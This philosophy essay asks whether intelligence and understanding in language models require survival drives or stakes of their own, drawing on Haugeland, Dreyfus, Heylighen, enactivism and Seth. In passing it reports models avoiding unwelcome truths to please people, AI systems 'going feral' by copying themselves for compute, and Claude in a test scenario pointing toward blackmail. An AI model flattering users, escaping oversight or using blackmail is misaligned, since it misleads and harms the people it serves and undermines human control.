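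Drexler agrees that developing AI resembles breeding domestic animals. He argues that survival drives are optional for AI because engineers can build, copy, update and restart a system without any effort on its part. Training a program to win a game, for example, does not teach it to want to play often. He accepts that a system that pursues long-term goals may have reasons to preserve itself, but denies that every capable system must pursue such goals. He worries more about systems that become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that harm them. The models that avoided unwelcome truths in Wang and colleagues' experiment behaved much as one would expect from this kind of selection.

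Drexler's argument only requires that *some* highly capable systems can work without survival drives. That possibility also counts against the view that intelligence requires such drives, but it doesn't rule out Hendrycks's prediction about which systems will win. A company could choose a riskier design because it earns more, even when a safer one would work.

Domestication also differs from AI development in its starting point. Dogs still have the hunger and fear that their wild ancestors evolved, and breeders changed only how dogs express them. Language models had no hunger to start with, and developers trained them on human text.

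Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could change if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power. Such systems would have ancestors that lasted or disappeared because of what they did, as the ancestry reading requires, and they might also have to keep themselves running. But their first skills in mathematics and programming would have come from training that rewarded accurate predictions and correct answers.

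## Whether a language model can understand without caring

Someone can accept that language models solve hard mathematics problems and still doubt that they understand a funny story. The American philosopher John Haugeland made the best-known argument for this doubt in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language". He wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He meant that nothing matters to a computer, and he thought a reader who cares about nothing can't follow much of what people write.

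### The rat in the trouser leg

Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, reproduces one of Haugeland's examples. A friend of his had a pet white rat that usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she could have crushed it by moving. She sheepishly took down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passersby applauded.

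Most people find this funny, largely because the friend was embarrassed. Haugeland argued that people can be embarrassed only if they have a sense of who they are, care about it, and can see that an awkward event threatens it. A reader with no such sense of self could list everything that happened to the rat and still not understand why the story is funny.

German has several words for "sheepish", which can suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful, and a translator has to appreciate the friend's embarrassment to choose the right one. Haugeland concluded that a computer would need a sense of self to handle ordinary language. He thought everyday conversation could be as demanding as literature.

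Haugeland argues that a system that cares about nothing will choose the wrong German word, and that even if it chooses the right one, it hasn't understood the story. But he also proposed testing understanding by whether a text enables a reader to answer the questions it would enable competent people to answer. Models now do well on that test. They can easily choose the German word for "bashful", and *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that they can explain jokes, though with notable limitations.

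Haugeland was right that a translator must know something about embarrassment, but it doesn't follow that the translator must be able to feel it. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community finds shameful without being ashamed of them herself. Haugeland could answer that the anthropologist has been ashamed of other things and reasons from her own case. He may be right about anthropologists, but models learned what embarrasses people from an enormous number of descriptions, a source he had little reason to expect in 1979.

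### Caring that isn't about survival

In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) rereads the essay with language models in mind. Haugeland described four ways in which making sense of something depends on a larger whole. A chess move makes sense only given the rules and the position. To tell what "it" refers to in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader needs to know what people do with wet coats.

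Sometimes the reader has to work out a whole situation. In another of Haugeland's stories, a man named Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. When the hook catches on a rock and then comes loose, he falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky, and is proud of having returned it. The story never states that the moon was in the sky all along.

Lastly, understanding depends on readers caring about who they are. Lemelin accepts that current models seem to manage everything except this. ChatGPT, for example, correctly identified the raincoat as the wet object and gave a sensible reason.

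In Lemelin's view, caring changes all of a reader's other abilities, so it is wrong to say that models have most of what understanding requires and lack one part. When a person and a model give the same answer about the raincoat, they are exercising different abilities. He also rejects the idea that people and models both read but do it by different means, as birds and aeroplanes both fly.

His account of caring comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. People find themselves in circumstances they didn't choose, become absorbed in daily routines, and act with a view to what they might become, and their own lives matter to them throughout. Lemelin gives the example of a biologist who studies cell division and cares about getting it right partly because her work is part of who she is. *Haugeland's understanding* treats this capacity to take responsibility as a condition of understanding.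 At its fullest, this responsibility means being ready to abandon a whole scientific framework that no longer works, even if one's career depends on it.

This is a different kind of stake from hunger. Lemelin explains that the "death" that matters is the collapse of a way of making sense of the world, not biological death. A bacterium can't face such a collapse, and a rat probably can't either. His argument therefore gives little support to the idea that intelligence depends on evolved needs. Connecting the two would require showing that only creatures that can starve can come to care about being good biologists, which Lemelin doesn't try to do.

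### Too many facts

A different argument concerns what a system without needs can't do. It starts from the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons in logic needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged, such as that moving a cup doesn't change the colour of the walls. With 50 possible actions and 100 facts, it might need almost 5,000 of these statements. Philosophers later used the name for the broader problem of how a system can pick out the facts that matter without examining all the others.

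In 1984, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions. This robot has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while the robot is still ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones.

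Possibilities can multiply until no computer could check them all, and Heylighen gives two examples. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

The philosopher Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, an updated edition of a book from 1972, argued that people don't start with a list of neutral facts. Their bodies and needs make some things stand out, as a stream does to a thirsty walker. In outline, the argument for needs is this:

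1. Any real situation contains endless facts, and almost any of them could turn out to matter.
2. No system can check them all, and a rule about which ones to check would need further rules about when to apply it.
3. Living things avoid this difficulty because their needs make some facts matter before any reasoning begins.
4. A system without needs has nothing else to do this job, so it will get lost in open-ended situations.

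In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to all organisms, including bacteria. Before an organism can reason its way to a solution, it has to turn a messy situation into a definite problem. They argue that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms do this. *Varieties of agency*, an editorial that summarises their paper, excludes algorithms for a slightly different reason, that they have no problem of relevance they need to solve. But a system that never faces a problem can't fail at it, so this version of the argument doesn't predict any particular mistake.

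The fourth step is the weakest, because needs only partly determine what an agent attends to. Dennett's robot needed its battery, but that need gave it no way to know that the bomb would come out with the wagon. A thirsty animal likewise has to know that a line of willows often means water. Its need sets the goal, but it relies on inherited biases and learning to pick out what is relevant to that goal. In Adler's experiments with *E. coli*, even which chemicals attracted the bacteria depended on their receptors, not on whether the cell could use those chemicals.

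### What a system without needs should get wrong

If the argument is right, language models should misunderstand sentences that depend on common sense, among other failures. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested this with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", in which "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Lemelin reports that researchers formerly involved with the challenge, including the prominent sceptics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, now concede that language models have overcome it. Others doubt that it ever measured common sense, which is a fair worry given that it turned out to be easier than people expected.

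A system that can't tell what matters should also go wrong during long tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an AI agent baking a cake with 98 per cent accuracy and still putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right and any mistake ruins the cake, the agent will fail about half the time on a 34-step recipe. To succeed half the time at a 500-step task, it would need to get each step right 99.86 per cent of the time, or notice its mistakes and correct them.

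When Barandiaran and Almendros wrote, models were still far behind people on tests of this kind. METR estimates that the best models can now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day. A system that easily got lost in irrelevant details would be unlikely to do that. But METR's tasks are more orderly than most of life, because someone has already defined the job and how to judge whether it has succeeded.

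The prediction fits the evidence better where nobody has defined the problem, as in the open-ended research that models did poorly. It might also hold for things that nobody asked a system to look for. Suppose an agent is checking a factory's invoices for arithmetic errors, and the invoices show that the factory stopped buying filters for its drinking water a year ago. A person might notice this and consider it more important than the arithmetic. Researchers could hide many such facts in routine work and compare versions of an agent with and without needs of their own. If the version with needs noticed more of the facts, that would be evidence for the argument. But a need for battery power has nothing to do with other people's drinking water, so it isn't obvious why having that need would help.

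### How a model finds what is relevant

A language model does have a mechanism for picking out what matters in a text, called attention. When the model processes a word, it compares that word with the earlier ones and gives each a score. It then turns the scores into weights:

weight of word *i* = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Here *sᵢ* is the score of word *i*. Suppose that when the model reaches "wet" in Haugeland's sentence, "raincoat" scores 3, "bathtub" scores 1 and "left" scores 0. If these were the only earlier words, their weights would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so information about the raincoat would have the most influence on what the model does next. Real models make many such comparisons at every word, and no single comparison has to settle what "it" means.

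The scores come from training rather than hand-written rules, so whatever has helped the model predict what people wrote counts as relevant.

Heylighen argues that values in organisms work as filters that direct attention to what has mattered for survival. People wrote with their own values and concerns, so a model that learns to continue their texts absorbs both. He thinks this lets models get around the frame problem by going straight to plausible next steps instead of comparing every possible one.

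Heylighen also denies that models have any drives. If the power to a data centre fails, the model does nothing to restore it, because keeping the computers running plays no part in its decisions. The numbers that store what the model has learned do not change during use. A user can prompt a model to say it feels anxious, but no trace of the anxiety remains once the user deletes the conversation. He concludes that models have acquired preferences but no inherent values.

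Heylighen's claim that models will be ethical by default is harder to accept. He points out that a model will almost certainly complete the phrase "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation, and he thinks a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material. But plausible text can also be unethical. In a crime novel, the plausible next step may be a murder, and in the test that Boudry discusses, Claude was placed in a story that pointed towards blackmail. This doesn't undermine Heylighen's account of relevance, though, because a blackmailer also has to work out which facts matter.

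### Relevance borrowed from people

If Heylighen is right, language models judge relevance well because they learned from text written by people with needs. A defender of the argument from stakes could count this as support, because the text would not exist if people had never felt hunger, fear or ambition.

That shows how today's models became able to judge relevance, but the argument was supposed to show that a system needs stakes *of its own*. Someone who has never felt pain can learn from other people's experience which injuries need a doctor, and can then act on that knowledge. In the same way, if a model can use what other creatures learned about relevance, having needs isn't the only way to judge what is relevant. Heylighen's account therefore counts against the fourth step of the argument, even though he agrees that models have no drives.

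The sense of what is relevant that a model borrows from human text can go out of date. In Cojocariu's example, a model advises settlers on Mars to take a walk outside for fresh air. Heylighen expects diminishing returns from further training on human text because models have already absorbed most of it. He thinks getting useful new data requires people, with their bodies, intuitions and values, supported by instruments and AI.

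Models can also learn what is relevant from sources other than text. AlphaZero learned from its own games which features of a chess position matter. It needed a standard of success and a great deal of practice. Models that learn from whether their programs run correctly get some of their sense of relevance this way too. A standard of success is harder to find for problems like raising a child or running a city, where a result may take decades to appear and people disagree about whether it is good. Having needs doesn't remove this difficulty, since people have needs and still disagree about these things all the time.

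Needs might still make learning faster. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from about 200 billion words. Reading that much at 200 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person about 5,700 years. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, about one two-thousandth as many, and already understands a good deal. Wanting food, comfort and company may help children concentrate on the words that matter. But children also see and touch the things people talk about, have parents who adjust what they say to them, and inherit brains that evolved for learning. The comparison can't show how much of their advantage comes from needs.

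### Why a model might not count as an agent

The cognitive scientist Anthony Chemero applied Haugeland's complaint to language models in a 2023 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. He argued that people, unlike models, are living bodies that are committed to their own survival and care about the world they live in, and concluded that models aren't intelligent in the way that people are. This is probably true, but models could still be intelligent in a different way. Few biologists would conclude that octopuses lack intelligence just because theirs differs from ours.

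Barandiaran and Almendros say more exactly what models lack. They apply three conditions for autonomous agency from enactivism, the school Di Paolo also belongs to. The table compares a model with the bacterium, the kind of case the conditions fit best.

| Condition | Swimming bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: its own activity produces it | Makes its own membrane and enzymes | Engineers build and run it |
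| Normativity: it generates its own norms or goals | Sugar is good for it because it needs sugar | Trainers and users supply the goals |
| Interactional asymmetry: it starts and sustains its own dealings with its surroundings | Swims without prompting | Waits for a prompt |

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. Engineers give models similar aids. They add external memory, have the model write a plan and criticise its own work, connect it to tools such as web browsers, or let several models check each other.

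These aids mainly affect the last condition, which Barandiaran and Almendros say models partly meet. An agent that works for hours after one instruction starts thousands of actions that nobody specifically requested. It still doesn't produce itself, and its overall goal comes from someone else. An agent that earned money to pay for its own computing would come closer to meeting the first condition, though it would depend on people to build and repair the computers.

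The conditions on individuality and normativity amount to the upkeep reading of the argument from stakes. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that the result depends on the theory of mind one starts from. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, they write, it is hard to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. They also reject the idea that models are merely stupid statistical machines. They call a model a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own.

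So their conclusion is about autonomy, and someone could accept all of it and still think models are intelligent. Concluding that models are not intelligent would also require the premise that only autonomous agents can be intelligent, which the argument from stakes was supposed to establish.

### Arguing from what a model lacks

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that systems like ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question normally requires understanding it, and normally involves believing something and intending to communicate it. They argue that understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions occur together, so a system that really does answer questions or make suggestions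 probably has all of them.

Critics often reply by listing things that models lack, such as a body, contact with the world, or goals of their own. Cappelen and Dever call this a game of lacks. For each item, they argue either that models have it or that a mind doesn't need it. They often support the second answer by pointing to people who lack the feature and clearly still think.

From the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in the brain who did almost nothing on their own initiative. They could sit for hours without speaking and reported that their minds were empty. Yet when someone gave them a question or a problem, they often did about as well as before the damage. They acted mainly when prompted, much as a language model does, but they still understood language.

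Haugeland's defenders can answer that these patients had cared about things for decades before they became ill, as Elliot had before his operation. Enactivists can add that the patients' bodies never stopped maintaining themselves. Both answers are correct, so a mind may still need to have had stakes at some point. But the patients show that a person can understand a question without much active concern about anything, which makes it harder to say what caring contributes to understanding at that moment.

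Critics also argue from how language models work. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without knowing any Chinese. Barandiaran and Almendros calculate that a person doing the arithmetic of a system like GPT-3 by hand would need about 500 million years of full-time work to summarise an essay of 1,750 tokens (words or parts of words) in 250 tokens. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a long process can amount to. This weakens Searle's example, but it doesn't show that the process is understanding.

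Cappelen and Dever's own starting point, that ChatGPT answers questions, is open to a similar challenge. Lemelin would deny that ChatGPT *answers* questions in the sense that requires understanding, just as he denies that it reads. If "answer" means only "produce a suitable reply", then a system can answer without understanding. Their opponents can therefore agree with them about what ChatGPT produces and still deny that it answers questions in the sense that requires understanding.

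### Is it only a definition?

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Even if each side is using its own definition of understanding, some definitions are better than others. Biologists had good reason to class whales as mammals rather than fish, because whales, like other mammals, breathe air, have warm blood and produce milk. Defining understanding to require caring would be similarly useful if the systems that care also had other important features in common.

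A surgeon who loses a patient through her own mistake may operate differently for the rest of her life. She may think about the case without being asked to, and check for the same danger in patients who seem to be at no risk. A language model whose weights stay fixed can write an excellent analysis of the same mistake without being changed by it. This is a good reason to treat the surgeon and the model differently when deciding whom to put in charge of a hospital.

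Much of this difference comes from memory, however. Engineers could save the model's analysis and train it to check for the danger in future, which would change it lastingly without giving it anything at stake. The difference also lies in what the surgeon does with her understanding, since she and the model may agree completely about which artery she cut, why, and what would have prevented it.

For this reason, the claim that an autonomous agent must have stakes describes a real group of systems, which make and maintain themselves and have many other features in common. The claim that understanding requires stakes is much closer to a choice of words. Lemelin grants that models and people give similar answers, and he names no question that a model would get wrong because it doesn't care. Someone may still prefer to reserve the word "understanding" for creatures with something to lose, but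 that preference is not evidence about what other systems can do.

### Seth on life and consciousness

Anil Seth's view that consciousness may depend on life can seem to support the argument from stakes. In his 2025 article on biological naturalism, he points out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and thinks a simulation of a brain might likewise fail to be conscious. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, partly by predicting and controlling the body's internal condition. Seth suggests that basic feelings arise from this process, and that the process may extend down to how cells maintain themselves. A computer program, by contrast, is separate from the machine that runs it.

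Heylighen cites Seth and agrees with him. He argues that a feeling is an experience of something as good or bad for one's own life, so a system with no life to protect has no feelings. He thinks adding a robot body wouldn't be enough, because it would consist mostly of inert material that needs only electricity. But he doesn't claim that only biological organisms could have experiences, and he describes language models as remarkably intelligent.

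In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers gave an influential argument against views like Seth's. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the original cells did. The person would go on talking and acting as before. If consciousness required living cells, it would fade or vanish at some point, while the person sincerely went on reporting vivid colours and pains. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded the chips would preserve consciousness. Seth doubts that such a replacement is possible even in principle, because neurons do more than pass on signals. Some seem to fire partly to help clear away waste, so a perfect substitute might need a metabolism too.

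Seth's reply is reasonable, because the argument works only if everything important about a cell is in its signals. But if the replacement were possible, the person would solve the same problems and follow the same stories throughout, whether or not consciousness survived. Seth and Chalmers could agree about the results of every intelligence test even if they disagreed about whether the person still felt anything. If the replacement isn't possible, perhaps some abilities depend on living cells, but someone would have to identify those abilities and show that machines can't match them.

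Seth's view could support the argument from stakes only if understanding requires consciousness, which is doubtful even for people. Most readers of the raincoat sentence know at once that the coat was wet, without consciously considering the bathtub and ruling it out.
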